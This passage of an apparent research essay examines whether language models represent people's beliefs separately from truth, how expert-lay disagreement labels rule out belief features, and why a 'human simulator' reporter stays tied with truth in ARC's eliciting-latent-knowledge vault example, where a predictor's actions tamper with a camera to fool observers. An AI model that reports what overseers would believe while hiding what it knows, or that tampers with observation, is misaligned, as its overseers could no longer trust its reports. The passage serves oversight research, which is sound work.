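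It is less clear how much these shifts depend on the particular person. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama the right biographical facts, the difference between era-believed and era-false statements was 0.88. With facts from the other characters' lives it was still 0.67, about three quarters as large, and with encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects it was 0.33. Much of the effect in Llama therefore seems to reflect a general shift toward historical opinion. On Qwen, only the right biographies gave a positive difference.

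### A separate direction for past belief

In an appendix to the same study, Sturgeon and colleagues test whether the model represents what a person of the era would endorse in the same way as what is true. They trained a linear probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, and it reached 95.2 percent accuracy. The cosine similarity between this probe's direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, on a measure where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is within the range they would expect for two random directions. The truth probe hardly distinguished the two groups, giving era-believed statements an average score of −1.10 and era-false statements −0.97, compared with +0.41 for statements that are true and were accepted at the time.

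This is the best evidence in these studies that a model has information about what people used to believe, separately from what is true. But the model's belief feature may still be related to its truth feature. Every statement used to train the era probe was false, so the probe could not use truth to tell them apart. It learned to distinguish falsehoods that people of the time accepted from those they did not.

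Suppose a model has one direction for truth and a perpendicular one for "false, but people believed it". The model could represent a person's beliefs by adding the two, since people believe mostly true things and some false ones. If the two directions had equal weight, the combined belief direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the truth direction. But a probe trained only on false statements would find only the second direction, which has a cosine similarity near zero with truth.

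The probe might instead have learned to recognize old scientific theories by how they sound. The instructions for generating era-believed statements called for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, while those for era-false statements called for things like invented historical events. A stricter test would apply the probe to true statements, where a feature for Victorian belief should give high scores to truths the Victorians accepted and low scores to truths they rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also don't specify whether a character's prompt preceded the statements, so the result doesn't show whether the model computes this information on every input.

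The comparison cannot show whether the truth probe tracks truth or what a well-informed person today believes, because its "true" statements are those that people today accept as true. Burns guessed that the language models of 2022 might contain only a feature for what a human would say, and that a separate truth feature would appear only in models with more knowledge than people have. Separating present-day knowledge from Victorian belief does not show that he was wrong.

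### Characters who know less than the reader

The clearest evidence for a belief feature comes from stories in which a character has a false belief. For example, a guard puts a diamond in the left drawer and goes home, and then a colleague moves it to the right drawer. The reader knows the diamond is on the right, but the guard still believes it is on the left. Psychologists use such stories to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others. The story specifies both whose belief it is (the guard's) and what evidence he has (what he saw before he left).

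*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports experiments on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some probes estimated whether a statement matched the belief of a story's protagonist, and others whether it matched the belief of an "oracle" who knows everything that happened. The researchers found linear representations of both beliefs across models and tasks, though these were biased toward the oracle's belief. A small neural network was more accurate than the linear probe, so some of the information does not lie along a single direction.

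According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the two models did on theory of mind tasks, including tasks on which the probes had not been trained. This suggests that the models use the information the probes read, which the probes' success alone does not establish. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a related result for models that process video. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads contained linearly readable information about the protagonist's belief, and the activations formed separate groups according to whether the protagonist and the oracle agreed.

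These experiments avoid the main weakness of the experiments with Alice, because the story does not need to state the protagonist's opinion and the model has to infer it from what the protagonist saw. But the protagonist is still someone the text describes, and the belief concerns a fact that the text supplies. A feature for where the guard thinks the diamond is would be useless in a biology textbook, so the model computes it when a story requires it. None of the five candidates corresponds exactly to such a protagonist. The author is the closest, since both are particular people whose evidence varies from text to text.

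### The reliability of the author

Almost every text has an author, whereas only stories have a protagonist, so a feature for the author's beliefs would be useful on almost every input. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model groups the sources of its training text into personas with shared characteristics, and that it can then use the persona to tell true statements from false ones and to predict what the same source would say on new subjects. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and from an artificial setting. In a similar, more recent toy world by Ravfogel and colleagues, a small model learned to infer from one claim whether the rest of the text would be reliable.

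Reliability is a property of the author, while a belief feature also depends on the statement. The two are nevertheless closely connected. Suppose r is the probability that the author is reliable, t is the model's own probability that the statement is true, and m is the probability that an unreliable author would believe it. If a reliable author believes whatever the model itself considers likely, then

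B(author; statement) = r × t + (1 − r) × m

For a common misconception, t might be 0.05 and m might be 0.8. If the author is reliable with probability 0.9, B is 0.045 + 0.08 = 0.125. If that probability is 0.2, B is 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65. The model could compute each author's belief from t, m and the probability that the author is reliable, without storing a separate feature for each author.

This bears on the dispute between Burns and his critics. A model that computes the truth, the common errors and the author's reliability on every input has few features in Burns's sense, but it can combine them into as many points of view as Huben imagined. The risk that a label-free method would mistake one of these points of view for the truth depends on whether the model combines the features in its activations, and on how prominent the result is. There is good evidence that models can infer something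 about an author's reliability, but much weaker evidence that they routinely compute a full belief feature for the author.

### Simulated people who know too much

Several of these results suggest that models simulate poorly informed people less faithfully than well-informed ones. Sturgeon and colleagues had models assert a claim in character, then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama models fine-tuned to play the historical characters defended true claims accepted at the time in 64.9 percent of cases, but false claims accepted at the time in only 14.2 percent. A Victorian who believed in the aether would have had no reason to give up that belief so much more easily than his correct ones. The models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, so their modern knowledge seems to have affected what the character would say.

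The models still distinguished the character's errors from other errors, defending era-false statements only 0.5 percent of the time. But a faithful simulation also requires the character to reject truths that his contemporaries rejected. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning did not specifically lower the truth probe's scores for those truths. More intensive character training did in Llama, and the resulting models defended era-believed claims 62 percent of the time and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Models can therefore come closer to simulating an ignorant person, but in these experiments that required more than prompting.

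The results on stories support the same conclusion. The probes for the oracle's belief worked better than those for the protagonist's, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while the all-knowing perspective is fairly stable. This may be partly because the model needs the facts of the story to work out any character's beliefs. If a simulation of a less-informed person tends to drift toward the information the model has, the feature for that person's beliefs will be wrong on fewer questions than the real person would be.

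### What the experiments establish for each candidate

In the table, "shown" means the experiments separate a belief from truth and from the simpler explanations, and "suggested" means they found something related to the belief. "Untested" means no experiment described here separates the candidate from the alternatives.

| Candidate | Verdict | Most relevant evidence | Does it appear without a prompt about the person? |
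|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reader | Suggested for readers of the past, untested for today's | The probe for era belief | Unclear |
| Relevant expert | Untested | None that separates the expert from truth | Unknown |
| Author | Suggested | Evidence that models infer reliability | Probably, at least for reliability |
| Community | Suggested | The prominence of political leaning | Yes for leaning, unknown for belief |
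| Idealized human | Untested | None | Unknown |
| Character described in a story | Shown | Probes and interventions on false-belief stories | No, the story has to describe the character |

Models contain a great deal of expert knowledge, but this does not show that they represent an expert's beliefs separately, because a model's own best estimate on a scientific question will usually draw on the same knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues' prompt about Professor Smith improved the accuracy of label-free methods on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. But accuracy also improved when they removed the professor and kept only the instructions about literal interpretation and careful research, so the improvement is not evidence of a separate feature for an expert's beliefs.

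A representation of the idealized human's beliefs is harder still to find. There are no texts by people who had unlimited time to think, so predicting text gives a model little direct reason to represent what they would believe. A capable model could presumably estimate those beliefs if asked, but this is a much weaker claim than saying the feature is present on ordinary inputs.

A convincing test for a representation of what the typical reader or the community believes would use bare statements, with no author, character or audience in the prompt. A probe for the group's beliefs would have to give high scores to truths and falsehoods that the group accepts and low scores to those it rejects, including on topics absent from the probe's training data. Changing the activations along the probe's direction would have to change what the model predicts members of the group would write, without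 changing the model's own answers. A feature that passed would be present even when nobody had asked about the group, so researchers could not remove it by leaving people out of the prompt. To distinguish it from a truth feature, they would need labelled statements that the group is wrong about.

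## What labels from expert-lay disagreement rule out

To separate truth from popular belief, researchers need questions on which popular belief is wrong and someone they trust is better informed. That person's answer is an expert-lay disagreement label.

### How much one label counts

Suppose the people supplying the labels make a mistake on 5 percent of questions, at random. If a particular candidate always gives the true answer, each label agrees with it with probability 0.95 and contradicts it with probability 0.05. The probability of getting a particular set of n labels, k of which contradict the candidate, is then

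0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.05ᵏ

To compare two candidates, we divide one of these numbers by the other. Cases where the candidates agree cancel, and each extra miss lowers a candidate's number relative to its rival's by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Five extra misses lower it by a factor of 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. If the reader's belief feature had five more misses than the truth feature, someone who began by thinking the belief feature a million times more likely would end up favoring the truth feature by about 2.5 to 1.

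People often have no firm opinion, which makes a label weaker evidence. If a candidate assigns probability p to the correct answer, the chance of seeing a label with that answer is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).

| Probability the candidate gives the correct answer | Chance of the label | Factor behind a candidate that is certain and right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 4.1 |
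| 0 | 0.05 | 19 |

Ten questions on which the reader is undecided lower the odds of his belief feature by a factor of 1.9¹⁰, or about 600. Three confident errors would lower them more.

If two candidates give the same answer to every labeled item, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly one, however many labels there are. More careful labelers don't help. With an error rate of 1 percent, each extra miss would divide a candidate's likelihood by 99, but both candidates miss the same items.

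This is why it pays to choose the questions. If a reader gets 2 percent of randomly chosen factual questions wrong, it takes about 250 labels to collect five of his errors. If researchers choose questions that he gets wrong nine times out of ten, it takes about six. (The multiplication assumes that the labelers err independently. If all five labels came from one unreliable textbook, they would count for little more than one.)

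### Burns's one to three bits

Burns thought that once researchers had listed a model's truth-like features, they would need only about 1 to 3 more bits of information to identify the model's own beliefs, and that needing even 10 bits would not be very different. One bit can pick out one of two equally likely candidates, three bits one of eight, and ten bits one of 1,024.

Labels can supply that much information quickly if the candidates disagree. An infallible label supplies the most information, one bit, when half the candidates give each answer. With a 5 percent error rate, the maximum falls to 1 − H(0.05), or about 0.71 bits, where H is again the binary entropy. Ten bits would then take at least 14 well-chosen labels, which is very few by machine learning standards.

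But a label can only distinguish between candidates that disagree on it. Suppose a model has eight equally likely candidates, and four of them, including truth, agree on every question that anyone can label. Enough labels will eliminate the other four, which provides one bit of information. Labels cannot supply the remaining two bits, so Burns could be right that little information is missing, and researchers could still be unable to get it from labels.

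Burns hoped to find the last bits without labels. On a question that only a superhuman model can answer, he expected a feature for what a human would say to be near 50/50 and a feature for the model's own belief to be confident, so researchers could pick the confident one. This would rule out a feature that represents the beliefs of a human who knows the limits of his knowledge, but not one that represents the beliefs of someone who is confidently wrong about things nobody has checked. People held confident views about the causes of disease and the age of the Earth long before anyone could test them.

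### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known collection of questions that people get wrong. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Examples include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and which relatives people may not marry in California, where first cousins may marry. The standard is literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false.

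Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely, tried them on OpenAI's GPT-3, and dropped the ones it consistently got right. They kept 437 questions and added 380 more without testing them. They didn't survey the public, so the collection doesn't show how many of these misconceptions the typical reader holds. A label can rule out a model of the typical reader's beliefs only if that reader holds the misconception, so a misconception that only one person in ten shares doesn't help.

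GPT-3's errors are a reasonable substitute for a survey because it learned from human writing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have confused it for other reasons, such as unusual syntax. But larger models generally did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA and better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception. We would expect this if larger models were better at predicting what people write, including their errors.

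TruthfulQA's labels are good at ruling out a feature for what an ordinary person would say from memory, but poor at ruling out one for what the same person would say after a quick search. In the human baseline, one participant answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes each. Lin and colleagues judged 94 percent of the answers true. That figure counts "No comment" as true, but 87 percent of the answers were both true and informative. A feature for what an ordinary person would say after a quick search would therefore match the labels on nearly every item. The 15 or so answers judged false are weak evidence against that feature, because a second person, who checked 100 of the questions, disagreed with 7 percent of the labels. Lin and colleagues suspect that both people made some mistakes, but some of the labels may be wrong too.

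### Questions that only specialists can answer

A search engine helps much less with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists designed to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34 percent right, spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. People with a PhD in the field, or working toward one, got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

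Non-experts on GPQA are closer to guessing than to believing a falsehood, so each label is weaker evidence than a label on a myth. If the feature for non-experts' beliefs always gives the correct option a probability of 0.34, and the labelers' 5 percent of errors fall equally on the other three options, each label counts against that feature by a factor of about 2.8. About 14 GPQA questions would then provide as much evidence as five firmly held misconceptions.

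GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, contains the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes it very good for ruling out that a feature tracks what non-experts believe, but nearly useless for ruling out that it tracks what experts believe, because the experts who checked each question agreed with the answer key. An expert working alone gets a quarter to a third of the full set wrong, so if the answer key is right, the full set separates truth from what the typical expert believes, but not from what the specialist who wrote the question believes.

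These labels help only if the model knows the answers. GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, so its best estimates must often have been little better than guesses, and even a perfect reading of its truth feature would have looked much like a non-expert's opinion. But Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists a score of 96.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

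Saturation makes GPQA less useful for ranking models but more useful for separating truth from lay belief, because the truth feature is now right on questions that most people get wrong. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether common truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capabilities. If they do, they are poor measures of safety, but a more capable model is still a better subject for this kind of test. GPQA has been in circulation for years, however, so a model may have seen its answers in training. A feature for "what the answer key says" would then match every label while representing the question writers' beliefs.

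### Surveys of experts and the public

A survey that asks experts and the public the same question measures how many members of the public believe a statement, which TruthfulQA and GPQA don't do. In 2014 Pew Research Center surveys, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that genetically modified food is generally safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. If the scientists' majority is right, this question favors a scientific-opinion feature at 0.88 over a public-opinion feature at 0.37 by a factor of about 2.2. Ten questions with the same split would make the ratio about 2,600 to one.

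This survey is weakened by the fact that most members of that association don't work on food safety. A physicist among them may know little more about genetically modified maize than an interested member of the public. Surveys of economists have a different weakness, which is that many questions ask what a government should do. Economists and the public may disagree on these because they want different things. If so, neither answer can serve as a factual label. Questions about what a tariff did to prices are more suitable, if economists largely agree on the answer.

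### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is an experimental design that compares people with different amounts of help. Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* as practice for supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Researchers choose a task at which a model is potentially better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good answers from the model without input from the experts, who only check the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

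In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants questioned a chatbot and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story in full.

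| Percent correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These numbers come from only four people per task, who each answered 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task but excluded one who did far better than the others without help. The 90 percent figure for experts on MMLU is a guess about how well a committee of experts would do.

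A participant who consults the model is a different human candidate from the same participant alone, because the index includes help. On 100 MMLU questions, the assisted participants would miss about 25 by the answer key, and the hypothetical committee about 10. The 15 extra misses are far more than enough to rule out the assisted non-expert. The participants' confidence would not have reliably exposed their errors, since the group was right on only 81 percent of the MMLU questions where its combined vote reached maximum confidence.

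Some of these errors are less useful as labels because participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model made confidently. If the model represented those claims as true, its truth feature would be wrong on the same questions as the assisted participants, and the labels would not separate that feature from a model of what the participants believed. The labels would separate them only where the model had stated something it internally represented as false, or where a participant had misunderstood it.

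The time limit on QuALITY produces a cleaner comparison because only the time changes, not the kind of person. A comment on Cotra's post recommends making non-experts this way, by taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. Labels from QuALITY can rule out a feature that tracks what a college-educated reader believes after five minutes, but they may not distinguish truth from what the same reader would believe after half an hour. In every version, though, the experts set the standard. Bowman and colleagues describe their evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision available, so sandwiching cannot rule out a feature that tracks what the experts believe.

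### Authors who share the misconception

Whether a misconception label helps rule out a feature that tracks the author's belief depends on the surrounding text. If a researcher presents "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" as an item in a medical quiz, a model may infer that the author knows the claim is false. A feature that tracks the author's belief would then match the label, so the label does little to rule it out.

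A label of "false" counts more strongly against the author's feature when the author seems less reliable. In the earlier example of a common misconception, B was 0.125 for an author who is probably reliable and 0.65 for one who probably isn't, while the model's own probability was 0.05. Each "false" label therefore favors the truth feature over the reliable-looking author's feature by a factor of only 1.08, and over the unreliable-looking author's by about 2.5. Reaching odds of 1,000 to one in favor of the truth feature takes about 90 such labels with the reliable-looking author and 8 with the unreliable-looking one.

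Researchers should therefore put the same statement into texts by different people, such as a letter from a credulous grandmother and a page from a medical textbook. A feature for the author's belief should change between the texts, while a feature for truth should not. This check doesn't need a label, but it can't distinguish a truth feature from one that tracks the beliefs of someone who stays the same across both texts, such as the typical reader.

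### Overturned expert opinion

Present-day experts supplied or would accept nearly all of the labels described so far. Questions that experts once got wrong can at least rule out that a feature represents what those earlier experts believed.

Medicine has many examples. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but researchers then showed that a bacterium causes a large share of them. In the same decade, cardiologists gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, until a randomized trial showed that two of those drugs increased deaths. Discarded theories provide more examples. A geologist in 1930 would probably have rejected the claim that continents move.

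Each of these labels counts against a feature for expert opinion only up to a certain date. The label about ulcers counts against a feature for medical opinion in 1975 but not in 2005. A collection of reversals from different decades would rule out expert opinion up to the date of the latest reversal, in the fields the collection covers. It might also distinguish individual experts' beliefs from their community's joint position, since a professional body can take years to withdraw official guidance that many of its members have stopped believing. Labels on such questions would count against a feature for the community's position but not against one for the beliefs of its better-informed members.

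The dataset of historical beliefs by Sturgeon and colleagues could serve this purpose. It contains 120 falsehoods that each character would have believed and 120 "era-disbelieved" statements, which are true today but which the character would probably have rejected. A feature for the character's beliefs should therefore get up to 240 labels wrong. But Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote the statements, and another version of Claude audited them, so anyone using them to rule out Victorian opinion would want historians to check a sample of the models' judgments about what a Victorian would have accepted. A Victorian would be undecided about modern facts rather than wrong, so each of these facts counts against the Victorian-opinion hypothesis by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 19.

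Forecasts whose outcomes we now know are another source, although each usually provides weaker evidence because good forecasters hedge. Suppose an expert gave each of ten events a 30 percent chance, and three of them happened. The expert was perfectly calibrated, but a feature that tracks the outcomes does better on every question, by a factor of about 3 on each event that happened and about 1.4 on each that didn't, for a total of roughly 270 to one. This works only if the outcomes were known before the model's training data ended. For later events, the model's best estimate is also a forecast and may be no better than the expert's.

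The next table combines these results. "Out" means that enough labels of that type would rule out the candidate, and "stays" means that the candidate matches those labels. Truth stays in every row, as long as the model encodes the correct answers.

| Labels | Typical reader, from memory | Popular consensus | Uninformed author | Expert of an earlier date | Present-day expert or expert community | Idealized human |
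|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that nearly everyone knows | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Out | Out | Out | Depends on the date | Stays | Stays |
| Specialist questions (GPQA Diamond) | Out, slowly | Out, slowly | Out, slowly | Depends on the date | Stays | Stays |
| Survey questions that divide experts and the public | Out | Out | Out | Depends on the date | Stays | Stays |
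| Questions that non-experts miss in sandwiching | Out | Out | Out | Depends on the date | Stays | Stays |
| Overturned expert opinion | Depends on how far the news has spread | Depends on how far the news has spread | Out if the text has the old view | Out | Stays | Stays |

The entries for popular consensus refer to what most people privately believe. The labels on misconceptions would not rule out the parents' forum with an accurate guide to health myths, because the forum's joint position matches them. The idealized human remains a candidate, assuming that more time and evidence would not lead a well-informed person to abandon a correct answer.

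The last row has mixed entries because a famous reversal eventually becomes common knowledge. Many people today have heard that bacteria cause ulcers, so that label no longer separates the public from experts. Researchers need both misconceptions and reversals to rule out models of what the public believes and of what past experts believed.

### The opposite of lay belief

Researchers can't use a set made up entirely of misconceptions to tell a truth feature from a feature for the opposite of lay belief. If the typical reader gives the wrong answer to every yes/no question in the set, the opposite answer is always right. Both features would then fit the labels perfectly, however many misconceptions the researchers added.

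If a linear probe can predict lay belief from a model's activations, reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant term produces a probe for the opposite of lay belief, because an output of p becomes 1 − p. A model with a linear feature for lay belief therefore doesn't need to represent anything more for a probe to learn the opposite.

Researchers using CCS could even make the reversal themselves without noticing. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the usual practice, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, is to compare the probe's answers with the labels and reverse the scale if accuracy is below 50 percent. On a set made up entirely of misconceptions, a probe for lay belief would score 0 percent. The researchers would reverse it, record 100 percent, and conclude that the probe tracks truth.

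Checking negations would not alert them, because the opposite probabilities pass the same check. Let L be the reader's probability for a statement, and let O = 1 − L be the opposite. If L is 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation, then O is 0.1 for the statement and 0.9 for the negation, and both pairs add up to one.

Conjunctions expose the problem because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and reversing the reader's beliefs reverses that rule. Suppose the reader is certain that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and that first cousins may not marry in California.

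| Statement | Reader (L) | Opposite (O) | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First cousins may marry in California | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The opposite feature labels the first statement false but the conjunction that contains it true, which no coherent set of beliefs allows. In general, O's value for "A and B" is the probability that the reader gives to "not A or not B", which is at least as high as O's value for either part, and usually higher. The third row also shows that the reader can be wrong about two statements but right about their conjunction. Here the conjunction is false, and he rejects it because he wrongly rejects one of its parts.

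A simpler remedy is to add questions on which experts and the public agree. The opposite of lay belief gets all of these wrong, denying for example that cats are mammals, and five of them put it behind by 2.5 million to one. Such questions are needed to rule out this opposite, even though they don't help rule out lay belief itself. The wrong options in GPQA have a similar effect if researchers turn each option into a separate true-or-false statement. If a non-expert thinks that each of four options is probably wrong, the opposite belief is that each is probably right, which is mistaken for three of them.

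The most systematic remedy is to use equal numbers of statements that are true and believed, true and rejected, false and believed, and false and rejected. With 25 of each, a feature that tracks truth gets all 100 right, one that tracks what people believe gets 50 wrong, and one that tracks the opposite of what people believe gets the other 50 wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues' categories provide the same balance for what people believed in the past. Without that balance, a set made up only of statements on which experts changed their minds would also fit "the opposite of what experts used to think".

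The misconceptions and the agreed facts should also cover the same topics. If all the misconceptions were about health and all the agreed facts about geography, a candidate that reverses popular opinion about health but matches it about geography could pass. Including a true health statement that most people believe, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, rules out a candidate that always reverses popular opinion about health.

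## Why the best-informed simulated human stays tied with truth

Labels from questions on which experts and the public disagree rule out features for what the public believes. Together with labels from cases where expert opinion was overturned, they also rule out features for what experts used to believe. They don't rule out a feature for the beliefs of someone who knows as much as the labelers. The extreme case is the best-informed simulator, a feature for the beliefs of a human who knows everything the labelers could find out. It is tied with truth because the two give the same answer on every labeled item. There is a short argument that more labels won't break the tie.

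### The argument

1. Every trusted label comes from a procedure that people can carry out, such as reading a scale, running an experiment or doing a calculation.
2. A person who has the outcome of such a procedure believes the answer it gives.
3. The human in the best-informed simulator has the outcomes of all such procedures.

The best-informed simulated human believes the labeled answer to every question, so a feature for his beliefs matches every label. The truth feature does too if the labels are right and the model knows the answers. Suppose researchers weigh a gold bar and label "This bar weighs more than 12 kilograms" as true. The label conflicts with the beliefs of someone who guessed from a photograph that the bar was lighter, but not with those of someone who read the scale. If the scale is faulty and the label is wrong, the label favors the belief feature over the truth feature,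 because the simulated human trusts the reading.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight ways of finding truth probes and warns that training on labels encourages a probe to predict what humans would label as correct instead of what the model believes. The three premises support the weaker claim that correct labels reward both kinds of probe equally.

### Better labelers and better simulators

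Christiano and colleagues found the tie while looking for a way to avoid it. In their vault example, an imaginary builder proposes a source of labels, and a breaker looks for a reporter that matches those labels but would still mislead people later. They assume the predictor and the humans each use a Bayes net, a network of variables such as "the camera works" and "the diamond is on the pedestal", linked by probabilities.

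In the first round, an observer who sees the video and the actions provides the labels. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning therefore matches every label.

The builder then takes labels from the operator who planned the tampering. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning gets these labels wrong wherever the tampering fooled the observer. But the operator shares the observer's general picture of the world, so the breaker's next reporter makes the best inference it can within that picture, like an observer with time to check every weakness. This reporter misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also gives the wrong answer.

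The builder gives the operator AI assistants to cover attacks that depend on unknown physics. Suppose harmless-looking steps can corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people didn't know about. An operator who has learned this can stage such an attack and label it correctly, and the previous reporter will give the wrong answer.

The breaker answers this time that teaching people everything the predictor has learned could take far too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more than training the predictor alone. In their example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The new bad reporter makes the best inference it can in the best human-understandable model that the available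 computation allows, and misses attacks that depend on anything outside that model.

Finally, the builder skips the explanations and uses a procedure called imitative generalization, which searches for the model that best predicts the video. A human who adopts that model then provides the labels. These labels could expose the previous reporter, but if the model has no variable for "diamond", the human can label only what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, because the adopted model and the human's own model divide the world into different things.

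| Source of the labels | Candidate they remove | Candidate that replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reporters that disagree with the observer | A copy of the observer's reasoning |
| Operator who planned the tampering | A copy of the observer's reasoning | Best inference in the human's current model |
| Operator who has learned new science from AI assistants | Best inference in the current model | Best inference in the best human-understandable model within the budget |
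| Human who adopts the best-predicting model | Best inference in the human-understandable model, if he can still answer | The same candidate again, if he can't |

People might still be able to interpret a model that they couldn't have discovered. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens give us the code of a simulation in which we live. Finding the diamonds in the code might take a few years, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands, because the right correspondence could be obvious once someone thought of it. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any model, and they don't have one.

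Christiano and colleagues claim that these failures are possible, but don't claim that they are likely. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a summary of a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the human simulator already includes unlimited rounds of AI systems helping people train further AI systems. The summary acknowledges that such a simulator might be too slow or complex to arise, or might answer every question correctly.

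### Labels that nobody had to work out

The first premise is close to true by definition, because people need some reason to trust a label. This applies even to labels from machines. A thermometer can record the temperature while everyone is asleep, but somebody has to read the record before it becomes a label, and that person then knows the answer. The same is true of labels from a second AI system. If researchers trust the system because it was right on 10,000 questions they could check, someone who knows its answers and its track record has the same reason to believe those answers.

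Simulated worlds are a better challenge, because the program specifies whether the diamond is in the vault, so the label is right even if the simulated video would fool everyone. Some contest entrants proposed training a reporter in many such worlds and then using it in the real one. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and worries that a reporter that gives true answers in a simulation might not do so outside it. Learned simulators wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would then have to find out what information those simulators contain.

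Labels from a simulation rule out a model of someone who has only the video, but not a model of someone who reads the program's record where there is one and otherwise relies on the video. This person is right in every simulation, but a real thief would fool him with a fake camera feed.

### Answers known by construction

Stubborn people are an exception to the second premise, because they may see a measurement and explain it away. We can easily rule out this exception by stipulating that the best-informed human accepts reliable results. Questions that someone constructs by starting from the answer are harder to rule out.

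Suppose a researcher multiplies the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633, then asks whether the smaller prime factor of 8,633 ends in 1 or 9. She knows the answer is yes without factoring anything. If she had started with two well-chosen thousand-digit primes, she would still know the answer, but no publicly known method would let anyone else recover the primes on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Someone who saw only the product could do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to "yes". The researcher seems to have a trusted label for a question that people can't answer.

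But this label doesn't refute the premise, because the researcher has the outcome and believes it. At most, the label counts against a person who was given the product without the primes. It may not do even that, because a model that sees only the product probably can't factor it either. The model's truth feature and its estimate of what that person believes would then both be at 0.5, so the label couldn't distinguish them.

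The example does expose a gap in the argument, because the premises describe the person but the labels test the model's simulation of that person. The researcher is certain of the answer, but a model without her primes has to put her belief at 0.5, as with the distant digit of π.

Christiano and colleagues note that perfect inference in the human's model is computationally infeasible, because the real world contains problems as hard as reading an encrypted message without the key. A simulator can therefore do only as much inference as its compute allows. But the predictor may already have solved a hard problem to forecast the video, and the direct translator can look up the solution while the simulator has to work it out again. Christiano and colleagues see some hope in this, because labels on such questions might favor the translator.

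Suitable questions are hard to find. Decrypting a message helps the predictor only if the message's contents affect the video. But if the message tells a robot to turn left and the video shows it turning left, a human who watches the video has learned the relevant part of the message. A useful question would concern something that affects the video enough for the predictor to infer it, but in a way that a simulated human couldn't work out from the video. Christiano and colleagues leave the search for a dataset of such questions to further research.

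### A human who changes with the labels

The third premise does the most work, because it defines the human by reference to the labels. When researchers invent a new way to check answers, the human in the best-informed simulator gains its outcomes too. Two claims about this are easy to confuse:

- For any human specified in advance, some possible set of labels counts against him, provided that people can eventually settle a question he gets wrong.
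- For any finite set of correct labels, some human matches them all.

Researchers can refute any rival they can name in advance, such as "what an economist believed in 2020". However many they refute, some human candidate remains, because we can choose the human after seeing the labels. In the same way, we can always find a whole number larger than every number in a finite list, even though no whole number is larger than all the others.

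The third premise goes further than the second claim because it assumes a single human who has the outcomes of every procedure that people could carry out. If there are always new procedures to carry out, such a human may not exist, just as there is no largest whole number. Whether an idealized human could be this person depends on what unlimited time and further evidence would add.

The Alignment Research Center describes a version of the problem in which increasingly careful overseers, H(1), H(2) and so on, supply the labels. Suppose H(n) detects tampering up to difficulty n, and researchers have labels up to difficulty 3.

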